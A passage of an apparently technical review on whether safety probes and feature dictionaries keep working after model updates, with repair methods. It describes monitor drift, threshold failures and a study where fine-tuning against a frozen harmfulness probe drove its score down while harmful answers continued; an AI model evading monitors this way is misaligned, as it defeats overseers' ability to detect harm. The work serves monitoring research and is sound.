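| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | −0.011 | 35.1° | +0.017 | 24.2° |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | +0.003 | 31.2° | +0.027 | 17.4° |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | +0.010 | 30.5° | +0.006 | 17.1° |

The result also held on prompts from another benchmark, OR-Bench, where the changes in AUC ranged from −0.015 to +0.053. The size of the rotation didn't predict the change in AUC. Tsatsos also built 38 comparison directions from unrelated labels, such as whether a prompt begins with "How", and distillation rotated them by similar amounts, so the rotation wasn't specific to safety.

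If rotation were the only change, the old probes should have kept 82–86% of the separation available in the distilled models, based on the cosine rule. They kept 88–98%. Tsatsos suggests that some of the rotation was at right angles to the probe's w, where it does no harm. The angle between two safety directions is therefore a poor substitute for testing the probe itself.

The old probes' AUC stayed level on the successors because a poorer fit and an easier task roughly cancelled out. Unsafe prompts were slightly easier to tell apart in the successors than in the base models, so a new probe trained on a successor always did better than the original probe had done on its base. The old probes scored 0.006 to 0.033 below these new probes on the distilled models and 0.010 to 0.027 below them on the chat models. The test is small. For the math model, the confidence interval after distillation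 reaches down to −0.045, and Tsatsos warns that the true uncertainty is larger than the intervals suggest.

### Why the two studies disagree

In both studies, a probe that learns to recognise unsafe requests from XSTest seems to survive ordinary fine-tuning. Duan's refusal-compliance monitor, which uses XSTest, was the most stable of the four, with a median loss of 0.005 and no operational failures. Tsatsos didn't test anything like the privacy monitor, so the good results on XSTest aren't evidence about that monitor.

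But the monitor's topic alone doesn't explain the disagreement. Duan's harmfulness monitor also detects harmful requests, from a different dataset, and it had a big drop in 36% of cells even though its AUC started higher than those of all four Tsatsos probes.

The size of the update doesn't explain the results either. Duan's small adapters did more damage to frozen probes than the extensive retraining behind Tsatsos's successor models. One difference is that Duan started from models that were already assistants, and the adapters changed how those assistants respond. Neither study isolates this factor.

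A more promising explanation is that the probes read activations at different positions. Duan used the last token of a prompt in chat format, just before the model begins its answer. The activation there may reflect the answer the model is about to give, which is what fine-tuning changes. Tsatsos used raw text with no chat format and averaged activations over the last eight tokens, which may reflect more of the request's wording. Duan has some evidence that position matters. In a check of 12 cells, probes that read the model's response lost 0.082 of AUC, while probes that read the prompt lost 0.030. Nobody has yet tested both prompt positions on the same set of updates.

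The gap looks larger than it is because Duan and Tsatsos report their results differently. Duan counts the share of cells that lost at least 0.05, while Tsatsos gives an average for each model, which can hide large losses. For example, with the layer held fixed, the average loss on the distilled Llama model was only 0.019, but the loss on XSTest prompts about historical events was 0.125. Duan also counts all six layers equally, whereas Tsatsos picked the best layer for each probe. That choice probably matters little, because the largest loss was 0.030 when Tsatsos tested a simpler kind of probe at every layer of every model.

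Even so, Duan found larger losses. The median loss after LoRA was 0.037 across all of Duan's monitors, while Tsatsos's worst average loss on XSTest was 0.011 in the main analysis and 0.019 with the layer held fixed. The simplest way to find out why would be to run Duan's privacy and harmfulness monitors on Tsatsos's models.

Until someone does, the conclusions that probes survive distillation and that fine-tuning breaks probes are both too broad. A developer can use Tsatsos's result for a monitor of unsafe requests that resembles the XSTest probes, but should expect trouble with a privacy monitor.

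### When the ranking survives and the threshold fails

Both studies rely mainly on AUC, but users of a monitor with a fixed threshold care about how many harmful requests it catches and how many harmless ones it blocks.

In Tsatsos's data, false alarms rose after distillation without a matching fall in AUC. OR-Bench includes 1,319 benign prompts that sound harmful. With the threshold fixed at 0, the same probes flagged 29–42% of these prompts on the base models and 38–68% on the distilled models. The AUC for separating these prompts from toxic ones changed by no more than 0.042, and it rose in two of the four families. The most likely explanation is an upward shift like the one in the worked example, with distillation raising the scores of benign and toxic prompts together.

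Duan reports one measure that is closer to practical use, the share of positive cases that a monitor catches when it may wrongly flag only 1% of the negatives. For the harmfulness monitor, this share fell by a median of 10 percentage points, while the median AUC fell by just 0.024, so the change in AUC understates the loss in the range where monitors operate. Duan doesn't say whether the monitor kept its old threshold after the model update. If Duan chose a new threshold to restore the 1% rate, a developer who kept the old one could see a greater loss.

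The effect of a shift in scores depends on how the developer uses them. Kramár and colleagues describe a system for Gemini with two thresholds. It allows requests that score below the lower threshold, treats those above the upper one as attacks, and has a larger, more expensive language model decide the rest. In their tests, passing about 8% of requests to the language model gave a lower error rate than using either the probe or the language model alone. If a model update raised all the scores, many more requests might fall between the thresholds, which would increase costs. If it lowered them, some attacks would fall below the lower threshold and the language model would never check them.

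A change of data can move a probe's scores as much as a change of model. On the unmodified base models, Tsatsos set a threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe XSTest prompts, but the same threshold caught only 19–34% of the toxic OR-Bench prompts. If a monitor's flag rate changes after an update, users may have started asking different things, so a developer needs to score the same prompts on both checkpoints before attributing the change to the model.

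### Training against a frozen probe

The most extreme shift comes from using a probe as a training target. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes experiments on two chat models that comply with harmful requests. The researchers trained a linear probe to detect harmful answers, froze it, and fine-tuned the model to lower the probe's score. For each token of an answer, the penalty was

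max(0, 1 + score)

so a token cost nothing once its score was at or below −1. A second penalty discouraged the model from changing its answers to ordinary prompts.

The probe penalty fell to zero, but the models kept giving harmful answers, and their harmfulness stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. The average probe scores of harmful and benign answers had fallen together until the harmful ones fell below the threshold and the probe stopped flagging them. A new linear probe could still separate the two groups, with an AUC of 0.88 on one model and 0.90 on the other, about the same as before training.

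The form of the penalty helps to explain why harmful and benign answers moved together. For any token with a score above −1, moving its activation in the direction −w reduces the penalty fastest. That direction is the same for both kinds of answer, so training pushes them the same way, and the penalty does not require the model to become less harmful.

When the researchers kept updating the probe during training instead, the models did become less harmful, and new probes could still detect harmfulness afterwards. The updated probe's weights rotated by as much as 90 degrees. This angle isn't directly comparable with Tsatsos's rotations of 17 to 35 degrees, which describe the line between group averages. Probe weights tend to differ more, and in Tsatsos's distilled models the old and new probes' weights were 39 to 48 degrees apart, although the safety directions had rotated by only 30 to 35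 degrees.

An ordinary update doesn't reward a model for lowering a particular probe's score, so routine fine-tuning is unlikely to cause a shift this complete. The experiment matters most to a developer who uses a probe in training and then wants to cite the same probe as evidence of safety. A low score then provides almost no evidence, because the training would produce it whether or not the behaviour had improved.

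### Longer training and lost information

Reinforcement learning can leave a probe's performance almost unchanged. In a preliminary run, Tsatsos applied the XSTest probes to models that other researchers had trained from the same bases by reinforcement learning alone. AUC changed by at most 0.002. The activations had barely changed either, so Tsatsos dropped these models from the main study, reasoning that they couldn't test whether a probe survives change.

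A frozen probe can become less accurate after longer or different training. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, followed a 7-billion-parameter model, Olmo-3, as it learned through reinforcement learning to write code. Their prompts assigned a task to each of several named items, and the probe predicted which task belonged to a given item. The accuracy of a probe trained on the starting checkpoint fell from 86.4% to 71.4%. A probe retrained at every checkpoint also became less accurate, but fell only to 79.2%.

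Retraining recovered about half of the loss here, compared with 98% in Duan's check. The remaining loss suggests that the information had become harder to read with any linear probe, although Ravulapalli and Chadha caution that their comparison can't separate rotation from lost information. The two RL results show that frozen probes don't always survive reinforcement learning, but because the probes were for different things, we can't conclude that one training run was harsher than the other.

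In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) found that the performance of frozen probes on very small models fell almost to chance within 1,500 further training steps in all three runs. The models still contained the information the probes had read, because a suitable linear transformation of the new activations restored the old probes' performance. Rotation alone recovered only about half of it. The rest required stretching or skewing the activations along 16 to 64 directions, so a single angle doesn't fully describe how training changes the activations.

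Dingeto distinguishes this drift from collapse, in which newly trained probes also fail. Collapse occurred when Dingeto trained a model's activations to match a simplified reconstruction of themselves. This training removed whatever the reconstruction left out.

Ordinary fine-tuning can have a similar effect on information that the fine-tuning objective doesn't require. Dingeto added an extra training objective to a 160-million-parameter model so that linear probes could easily detect whether certain words had appeared in the text. After 250 steps of fine-tuning without that objective, the AUC of new probes for one set of these words fell from 0.98 to 0.83. By 2,000 steps, it was close to the AUC for a model never trained with the extra objective.

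Training a new probe on the updated model can help show why the frozen one failed. If the new probe works, the activations have moved. If it fails too, the information may be gone, or a linear probe may no longer be able to read it.

A probe's AUC can also fall because the model's beliefs have changed, even if the probe still works. In *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on synthetic documents, such as fake news articles, that mention invented companies and products. They then used probes from the unmodified models to separate real things from fictional ones. On Qwen3-14B, the AUC fell from 0.84 to 0.65 after the first stage of this training. But the model itself had become worse at telling fact from fiction. In a separate test without probes, the probability it assigned to the Tyrell Corporation, a fictional company, being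 real rose from 3% to 53%.

The old probe may therefore have been correctly reading a more confused model. Testing the probe against labels that describe the world, such as "real" and "fictional", can't distinguish this from a stale probe. Labels for the input itself, such as whether a text contains a phone number, avoid the problem because a model update doesn't change the text.

### What small open models can show about frontier models

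The geometry applies to a linear probe on a model of any size, and so does the lesson about thresholds. If AUC can hold steady in an 8-billion-parameter model while false alarms multiply, a frontier developer has no reason to assume that a steady AUC means the probe still works.

The failure rates don't carry over in the same way. Duan's 43% figure comes from three adapters, four monitors and two models, the larger with 7 billion parameters. Frontier developers combine several kinds of training in one update, often on a far larger scale, and the results above give no formula for predicting the combined effect.

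There are hints that old probes hold up better on larger models. On Llama-3.3-70B, Nutter and colleagues' training lowered the AUC only from 0.84 to between 0.80 and 0.83. Boxo and colleagues found that deception probes work better on larger models, and by the cosine rule a probe with better separation loses less AUC from the same rotation. The evidence is thin because the 70-billion-parameter model belongs to a different family from the smaller one, and because the training changed the beliefs that the probes were reading.

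The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further tests on Gemini 2.5 Flash passes each activation through a small neural network, takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens, and uses the highest of these as its score. It has no single vector w, so activation shifts in many directions can affect the score. Because the score is a maximum, one unusual stretch of text could also trigger a false alarm after an update, even if the average activation had hardly moved. A more complex probe isn't necessarily safer to reuse. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, models evaded frozen non-linear probes as well as linear ones.

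## Whether feature dictionaries and circuit explanations carry over after fine-tuning

A feature dictionary is harder to check than a frozen probe. A developer can check the probe against a few hundred labelled examples, but a dictionary may have a million features, each with its own description, and nobody has labelled examples for all of them.

Wang and colleagues found a "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o. If OpenAI retrained the model and wanted to keep citing this feature, three conditions would have to hold. The dictionary would have to reconstruct the new activations, meaning that its active features still add up to something close to the real activation. The feature would have to be active on the same sort of text, so that its description still fits. It would also need the same causal role, so that adding it still makes the model misbehave. A dictionary can meet the first condition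 without meeting the other two, and most of the evidence that dictionaries carry over is about the first.

### Reconstruction usually survives

In 2024, researchers trained one dictionary on the base version of Mistral-7B and another on its chat version. They replaced the chat model's activations at a middle layer with each dictionary's reconstruction and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text. On a scale where 100% means no damage and 0% means as much damage as setting the activations to zero, the base dictionary scored 98.85% and the chat dictionary scored 99.01%.

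This scale is generous because zeroing a layer raises the model's prediction error from 1.70 to 10.37. In absolute terms, the base dictionary still added only about 0.10 to the error, compared with 0.09 for the chat dictionary. The researchers excluded a small share of unusually large activations, which the dictionaries reconstructed badly. The method failed on Gemma v1 2B, whose chat weights are unusually far from its base weights.

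Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, tested six newer models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. Running the base model on chat conversations instead of web text increased the base dictionary's unexplained variance by about 5%. Switching to the chat model's activations added only another 2–3%, so the change in data worsened the dictionary's fit more than the change in weights did.

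Repeated updates can do more damage. In *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026) retrained two small models five times in a row, each time on text generated by the previous version. They trained a control series on the same amount of ordinary text. On Pythia-160M, the original dictionary performed worse relative to the control with each generation. On Gemma-2-2B, the damage was mostly in the late layer. This is a harsh test, since by the fifth generation the Pythia model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) was 2.1 times the control's.

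### Why good reconstruction doesn't guarantee useful features

When Gupte and colleagues trained the old dictionary further on the new activations, reconstruction largely recovered. They then trained probes that could use only the one, two or five most relevant features. On Pythia, probes that used every feature recovered, but these limited probes stayed worse than in the control series, so the information was still there but had spread over more features. Results on Gemma varied by layer.

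Gupte and colleagues explain how this can happen with a simplified dictionary that has no sparsity requirement. Let the columns of W be the feature directions, at right angles to each other and each of length 1. The dictionary reconstructs an activation h as WWᵀh. Now replace W with W′ = WQ, where Q is any rotation. The new reconstruction is

W′W′ᵀh = WQQᵀWᵀh = WWᵀh

so it is exactly the same, even though every feature may have changed. Suppose one feature tracked deception and another tracked sarcasm, and a text scored 1 on the first and 0 on the second. After Q turns the pair by 45 degrees, the text scores about 0.71 on both, and neither description fits. A real dictionary has less freedom to do this, because training penalises having many features active at once, but the Pythia result suggests that the penalty doesn't fully prevent it.

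*Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) similarly reports that dictionaries for fine-tuned models had much lower reconstruction error than dictionaries for base models but were far worse for detecting machine-written text. The subject models also differed, so the dictionaries may not fully explain the difference in detection.

### Feature drift

After fine-tuning, the same dictionary can also still reconstruct activations well by using different features to describe them. Galichin and colleagues ran the base and chat versions of each model on identical text and compared the activations by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The similarity was below 0.9 for 13% to 17% of tokens, depending on the layer.

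On these tokens the base dictionary still captured much of what was new in the chat activation, but the active features had changed. The number of features active in both versions, divided by the number active in either, ranged from 0.1 to 0.5. The dictionary allows 100 active features per token, so between about 18 and 67 were the same. Galichin and colleagues picked these tokens because their activations had moved a lot, so the overlap across all tokens is presumably higher.

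They call this change feature drift and conclude that fine-tuning mostly changes when existing concepts are active, without creating new ones. If so, feature descriptions would be more likely to stay accurate, but the overlap figures can't establish this. Suppose a feature described as "apologies" becomes active on requests for bomb-making instructions. The overlap would fall by the same amount whether the chat model is preparing to apologise, in which case the description is still right, or the feature now responds to danger, in which case the description is out of date.

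### What a high cosine similarity misses

*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) looks for feature-level changes in activations that seemed almost unchanged after fine-tuning. Chopra fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B separately on four tasks and ran the activations from before and after fine-tuning through a frozen dictionary of 262,144 features. The table gives the average cosine similarity between the original and fine-tuned models, first for their activations and then for their feature scores.

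| Fine-tuning task | Activations, layer 7 | Activations, layer 22 | Features, layer 7 | Features, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical inference | 0.996 | 0.960 | 0.874 | 0.557 |
| School mathematics | 0.996 | 0.968 | 0.894 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.998 | 0.980 | 0.898 | 0.707 |
| Calling software tools | 0.999 | 0.976 | 0.949 | 0.873 |

Two vectors of length 100 with a cosine similarity of 0.96 are 28 units apart, and many features contribute much less than that. A feature with a score of 6 and an activation threshold of 5 switches off if the activation moves slightly more than 1 unit in the direction that lowers the score. The average also hides tokens that changed far more than the rest. A high cosine similarity therefore shows that the largest components of the activation are intact, but it is weak evidence about any one feature and its label.

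Part of the drop may come from weak features near the threshold, where a tiny change in score can turn a feature on or off. The lower figures therefore don't prove that the labels failed, either. Applying random shifts of the same size would show how much of the drop comes from this effect.

Chopra also examined which features switched most easily when the original activations moved in the main directions of the fine-tuning change. In layer 22, programming features were the largest group after training on logical inference (four of ten features, or 40%) and on mathematics (five of twenty, or 25%), though neither task involves code. Chopra also concludes that safety training is unusual in disrupting early layers more than late ones, based on 30 features in early layers and 10 in late ones. But the method selects ten features for each unusual direction of change, so these counts represent only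 three directions in early layers and one in late layers.

The descriptions came from Neuronpedia, a public database, and applied to the original model. Chopra didn't re-score them after fine-tuning, so we can't tell whether the model had begun to use programming concepts for logic problems or whether "programming" had become the wrong description. An examiner could test this directly by having a judge re-score the old descriptions on the updated model. The same judge should also score them on the original model, using the same texts, since a description may have been poor to begin with.

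### Circuits that survive with additions

A circuit is a set of model components that together perform a task. A circuit explanation is a stronger claim than a feature description because it specifies which components perform the task and how. Some circuit explanations remain largely accurate after fine-tuning.

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, studied how Llama-7B keeps track of objects. The model is given a list of seven boxes and their contents and has to output what is in one of them. They traced this ability to 72 attention heads, which are components that move information between tokens. They then tested the same 72 heads in three fine-tuned versions of the model, switching off all the other heads by fixing their outputs at average values.

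| Model | Fine-tuning data | Accuracy, full model | Accuracy, the 72 heads | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | None | 66% | 66% | 100% |
| Vicuna-7B | User conversations | 67% | 65% | 97% |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with LoRA | 82% | 73% | 89% |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, all weights | 82% | 72% | 88% |

Random sets of the same number of heads got almost nothing right. The groups of heads also kept their roles, such as passing along the position of the right box. But when Prakash and colleagues searched the two arithmetic models from scratch, they found circuits of 175 heads that included nearly all of the original 72. The old explanation was still true of these models but had become incomplete. An auditor who monitored only the original heads would miss about a hundred others.

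Jain, Kirk and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023), using small artificial models whose abilities they knew in advance. In one test, they built a model to count one letter and fine-tuned it to count another. In some of the training strings, the two counts always differed by the same amount, so the model could succeed by counting the old letter and adding a constant. They call such an addition a wrapper, and could often remove it by deleting a few weights or neurons, which restored the original ability.

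Safety training that seems to have removed a dangerous ability may only have put a wrapper around it, so a finding that the ability is absent may be wrong. Jain and colleagues warn that someone could remove the wrapper by accident while fine-tuning the model for an unrelated purpose. A circuit that performs the dangerous task would therefore still be worth monitoring even when the model no longer shows the behaviour.

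### Refusal depends on how the model learned it

Llama-7B could already track objects before its fine-tuning, but a base model mostly learns to refuse harmful requests in post-training, the stages that turn it into an assistant. Explanations of refusal carry over less well than explanations of object tracking.

Galichin and colleagues used one dictionary on the base and chat versions of Gemma-2-2B and ranked its features by how much more active they were on harmful requests than on harmless ones. Only 5 of the top 64 features were the same in both. They then combined each set of 64 into a single direction and tested it on the chat model. Removing the direction built from the chat model's features cut the share of safe responses to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%, while removing the one built from the base model's features cut it only to about 70%. Adding the chat model's direction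 made the chat model refuse about half of harmless requests, but adding the base model's direction almost never did.

A list of refusal features compiled on the base model would thus have been nearly useless for the chat model, even though the dictionary reconstructed both models' activations well. Some of the difference may come from the setup, because the two models received prompts in different formats, and Galichin and colleagues read the base model's activations at a line break and the chat model's at the end of its chat template.

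The training method also matters. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, used three methods to teach three base models to refuse: imitating example answers, imitating answers that first reason about whether the request is safe, and learning from pairs of better and worse answers. In every model, each method produced a different refusal direction, and the direction from the reasoning method differed most from the other two.

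The components behind refusal also differed between training methods. In Llama-3.1-8B, after plain imitation, one attention head in layer 30 had the largest effect, and it worked against refusal. After training with reasoning, the largest effect came from the layer 31 feed-forward block, which processes each token's activation separately, and it promoted refusal. After training with paired answers, the effect was spread over several feed-forward blocks.

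Part of this variation may be noise. When Nguyen and colleagues resampled their test prompts, the ranking of components in Gemma-2-9B was stable for the reasoning method, with a correlation of 0.93 between rankings, but unstable for the other two, at 0.45 and 0.39. The data also differed, with about 11,000 prompts for the paired-answer method and 20,000 for the others. Even so, the experiment shows that a diagram of how one model refuses is poor evidence about another model built from the same base with different post-training. Because all the models started from a base version, it doesn't show what happens to an existing refusal circuit when a developer fine-tunes a finished assistant again.

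### Information that stays while its use changes

A model can also keep a piece of information but use it differently. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) uses "readout" for the step from internal representation to answer. The study asked six open-weight base models and their post-trained versions whether German texts came from a person or an AI, and compared the answers with what linear probes could detect. The measure was again the separation d′, where 0 means guessing and a negative value means the model ranks the texts the wrong way round.

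Probes separated the texts well in every model, but the models' own answers were close to chance or worse, and post-training lowered the answers' d′ by a further 0.34 on average. When Laubrock moved probes between the base and post-trained versions, d′ fell by at most 0.15 on average for probes on the words of the text. For probes on the last token of the prompt, where the answer forms, it fell by 0.7 to 1.9 in the upper layers.

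To locate the change, Laubrock used activation patching, which here meant copying activations from one version of a model into the other. On summaries of textbook chapters, fine-tuning reduced the d′ of Apertus, an 8-billion-parameter model, from 0.43 to −0.04. Copying the base model's activations for the text into the fine-tuned model at layer 16 of 32 didn't help, but copying those for the question and answer cue after the text restored d′ to 0.41. At this depth, then, the two versions differed in how they used the text to answer the question.

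Post-training can also improve the readout. Laubrock tested statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", and probes could tell true from false perfectly in every base model. The Apertus base model's own answers had a d′ of −0.88, so it tended to rank false statements as more likely to be true than true ones. After fine-tuning, the d′ of its answers rose to 4.54, the highest value the test could register, while the probe's score stayed the same.

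Laubrock finds that fine-tuning changed how the model OLMo 2 encodes negation. Copying only the fine-tuned activations for the statement itself into the base model at layer 12 produced 82% of the improvement from fine-tuning. In three other models, the share peaked at between 19% and 45%. A probe that already scores perfectly can't detect such a change. In Apertus, the lower-layer text activations also carried part of the change on the textbook summaries.

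The meaning of a direction can change as well. Laubrock trained probes on simple statements without "not" and applied them to negated ones. In the base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus, these probes ranked false negated statements above true ones, apparently because they tracked whether the city and country in a statement belong together. Probes trained the same way on the fine-tuned versions ranked the negated statements correctly. "Truth" would therefore describe the direction better after fine-tuning than before.

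The readout can depend on very little training data. Laubrock fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations plus about 2,000 news articles correctly labelled as written by people or AI. The model's answers became almost perfect on new articles, with a d′ of 4.28, but d′ fell to −0.58 on short chat messages, where different features of style distinguish AI writing from human writing.

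If the coding assistant's deception probe still scores an AUC of 0.95 on checkpoint B, the model still carries information about deception, but the score doesn't show whether that information affects what the model does. If the safety argument relies on such an effect, the developer also has to repeat the steering or patching test on that checkpoint.

### Quantization is less harmless for features than for probes

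Duan's study of frozen probes found that quantization did almost no harm. A second study qualifies this. Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, ran the same text through original and quantized versions of Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-70M, with one frozen dictionary for each model. For each feature, Duan calculated the correlation between its activity in the two versions. A feature survived if the correlation was above 0.9 and counted as damaged if it was below 0.5. These are the results for Gemma:

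| Bits per weight | Change in perplexity | Features that survived | Features damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | +2.6% | 99.1% | 0% |
| 7 | −5.6% | 81.3% | 0% |
| 6 | +4.0% | 51.3% | 0% |
| 5 | +17.7% | 27.7% | 5.9% |
| 4 | +46.1% | 12.4% | 54.7% |

At 7 bits, the model predicted text slightly better, but almost a fifth of its features fell below the cut-off. A developer who checked only the model's performance would have seen nothing wrong. The perplexity figures depend on how they are measured, and by another method the 6-bit model also improved, but this doesn't affect the feature counts. Pythia showed the same pattern, with 98.3% of features surviving at 8 bits and 14.5% at 4 bits.

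At 8 bits, both studies support the view that quantization is benign. At 4 bits they seem to conflict, because none of the frozen probes failed outright. The quantization methods explain some of this difference. Duan simulated plain rounding for the dictionary test, while the probe study used methods that developers deploy, several of which limit the error more carefully. The interpreters also differ, in that a probe combines evidence from the whole activation, while a feature may depend on a weak signal that rounding can obscure. On Gemma at 6 bits, 92% of the features with the highest peak activity survived, compared with 5% of those with the lowest. Testing the same dictionary with the deployed methods would show which explanation matters more.

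The cut-off of 0.9 is also strict. On Pythia at 6 bits, lowering it to 0.8 raises the survival rate from 62% to 80%. Most of the features that failed at 6 or 7 bits were blurred, and a blurred feature may still roughly fit its description. Duan didn't test the descriptions or steer with the features, so the features' causal role after quantization is unknown.

*Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) reports that small, heavily quantized models can still write rare words but lose the ability to define them. It suggests that this may happen because a model can retrieve one blurred feature but can't assemble a precise meaning from many. That explanation is a guess, because the experiments looked only at the models' output.

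A developer who audits a full-precision model and deploys it at 8 bits can probably keep the feature labels after a brief check. If the deployed model uses 4 bits, the developer should check the features on that version before citing them.

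## Repairing an outdated probe or feature dictionary, and predicting which will fail

When a probe fails on a new checkpoint, the developer may not need new labels to fix it. In most of Duan's tests, the activations still carried the information, but in a direction the old probe didn't read. The repair that takes the least effort is to find that direction by comparing how the two checkpoints process the same text.

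### How realignment works

Realignment translates new activations back into old ones and leaves the probe alone. It has four steps:

1. Run a set of unlabelled prompts through the old checkpoint and save the activation x for each prompt at the probe's layer.
2. Run the same prompts through the new checkpoint and save the activations x′.
3. Find the matrix A that brings Ax′ as close as possible to x on average, for instance by least squares.
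4. From then on, compute h(Ax′) instead of h(x′), where h is the unchanged probe.

An affine map also adds a constant vector c, which corrects for a shift that affects all activations equally. With a linear probe, the repaired score is

w·(Ax′ + c) + b = (Aᵀw)·x′ + (w·c + b)

This is a linear probe with weights Aᵀw, so it takes no more compute to run than the old one. If the developer fits A by least squares, the result is the same as training a new probe on the new checkpoint to reproduce the scores the old probe gave the same prompts on the old checkpoint. Nobody has to label the prompts, but the repaired probe copies the old probe's mistakes.

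To fit A, the developer needs either the old weights or stored activations from the old model. For a model with 4,096 components per activation, storing activations from 50,000 prompts at one layer and one position takes only about 0.4 gigabytes at 16-bit precision. The fit also needs more prompts than the activation has components, or a penalty that keeps the entries of A small.

### What realignment has repaired

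Duan tested realignment as one of five options, ordered from least to most effort: do nothing, realign, recalibrate the scores, train a small classifier on a few labels, and retrain fully. Each cell got the first option that recovered at least half of the lost AUC or brought it above 0.70. Of 216 cells, 105 had not declined enough to need repair, and realignment fixed the other 111.

| Monitor | Cells repaired, out of 54 | AUC before the update | AUC after realignment |
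|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 51 | 0.855 | 0.853–0.861 |
| Harmfulness | 27 | 0.951 | 0.954–0.958 |
| High-stakes | 24 | – | – |
| Refusal-compliance | 9 | – | – |

Recovering half of the loss is a lenient standard, but the privacy and harmfulness monitors recovered much more. Duan fitted one map for each model, update and layer, so the same map could repair several monitors. The prompts used to fit the maps were separate from the test data. As controls, Duan replaced the map with a random rotation and fitted it on shuffled pairs, in which the old and new activations came from different prompts. Both controls made the probes worse, so the real maps must have captured how activations for the same prompt had moved. Because realignment was always enough, the experiment provides no evidence about the more demanding repairs.

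Working with very small models, Dingeto restored the probes in all nine cases by fitting an affine map to about 7,000 pairs of activations. In three cases, the model had trained for longer. In the other six, Dingeto moved a probe between models trained from different random starts, which is a harder test than an ordinary update. Rotation alone recovered only about half of what the probes had lost, and maps that could change only one or four directions recovered almost nothing, so a developer should fit a general map, even though a rotation would need less data.

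Both studies judge success by how well the probe ranks or identifies examples, so a developer still has to check the threshold. Least squares pulls uncertain predictions towards the average. If the map explains 81% of the variance in the old scores, a prompt that used to score 3 points above average will now typically score about 2.4 above it. The ranking may hardly change, but a threshold 2.5 points above average would start to miss such prompts.

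No linear map can recover information that a linear probe can't read from the new activations. In Ravulapalli and Chadha's coding model, retraining the probe recovered only about half of the lost accuracy, so realignment probably wouldn't do much better. Dingeto had used an extra training objective to make certain words easy for probes to detect, and tried to prevent this kind of loss by applying that objective at every tenth step of fine-tuning. New probes then had AUCs of 0.85 and 0.90 on the two groups of target words, compared with 0.79 and 0.81 without it. This method requires control over the model's training, which an outside auditor doesn't have.

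### Retraining from labels

Duan recommends trying realignment first and retraining only the monitors that remain stale. That order makes sense if labels are hard to get, but often they aren't. Whether a prompt contains a phone number doesn't depend on the model, so a developer who kept the original labelled prompts can run them through the new checkpoint and fit a new probe. This doesn't require old activations or copy the old probe's mistakes. Realignment is more useful when the labelled data is private or lost, or when many probes read the same layer.

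Retraining takes more work if the labels describe the model's own behaviour. For a deception probe, someone has to produce and label examples of honest and deceptive answers from the new checkpoint. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* describes two ways to refit a probe on a model that keeps changing. The researchers either continued training the probe from its current weights for a fixed number of steps after each model update, or discarded the weights and started again.

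### Describing activations by their angles

Another approach is to build the probe so that it depends less on the model's coordinates in the first place. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, describe each activation by its angles to the activations of a few hundred reference prompts:

rᵢ(x) = arccos( x·aᵢ / (|x| |aᵢ|) )

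Here aᵢ is the activation for reference prompt i. The paper calls these prompts anchors, but they need no known answers, unlike the anchor sets examiners use to check an interpreter. The probe takes the angles as its input. If an update rotates every activation the same way and the developer reruns the reference prompts on the new checkpoint, the angles stay the same, but stretching changes them.

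Bakker and Louizos trained probes on XSTest, froze them, and then fine-tuned two Qwen models to refuse harmful requests, with LoRA or QLoRA on 256 or 512 examples. The table shows the range of average AUC losses across these four updates.

| Probe | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, one layer | 0.080–0.098 | 0.048–0.081 |
| Angles, one layer | 0.040–0.074 | 0.065–0.130 |
| Angles, six layers combined | 0.033–0.042 | 0.001–0.012 |
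| Angles, six layers combined, reference prompts run again | 0.032–0.065 | 0.002–0.015 |

The six-layer version held up best, and much of the benefit may come from combining six layers, which would dilute the damage to any one of them. Giving an ordinary probe all six layers would test this. The benefit probably doesn't come from angles surviving rotation. If it did, rerunning the reference prompts should have helped, but this made little difference to the six-layer probes or made them worse. The best results came from keeping the old checkpoint's reference activations, and in that case a rotation does change the angles. With only one layer, angles did better than ordinary probes on the smaller model and worse on the larger one.

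The first row of the table also weakens an earlier conclusion. Duan found that XSTest probes barely declined after fine-tuning, including on Qwen2.5-7B, but Bakker and Louizos found substantial losses on the same model. The two studies used different fine-tuning data. Bakker and Louizos also report means across layers, while Duan reports medians, so a few badly affected layers could explain part of the gap. Even so, a developer can't assume that a monitor of unsafe requests will still work after fine-tuning just because one study found little decline.

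Angles have a clearer advantage when a developer replaces the model. The number of angles depends only on the number of reference prompts, so a probe can run on a model with a different number of layers or longer activations. Bakker and Louizos combined all layers and moved probes between six models. They used the probe from whichever model's probe worked best on the other models for which they had labels. On BeaverTails, a set of prompts that can elicit unsafe answers, the AUC was 0.864 for transferred probes and 0.949 for probes trained on the target model. On Toxic-chat, which contains real conversations, the AUCs were 0.836 and 0.875, respectively. The losses from transferring probes were larger at a false-alarm rate of 10%.

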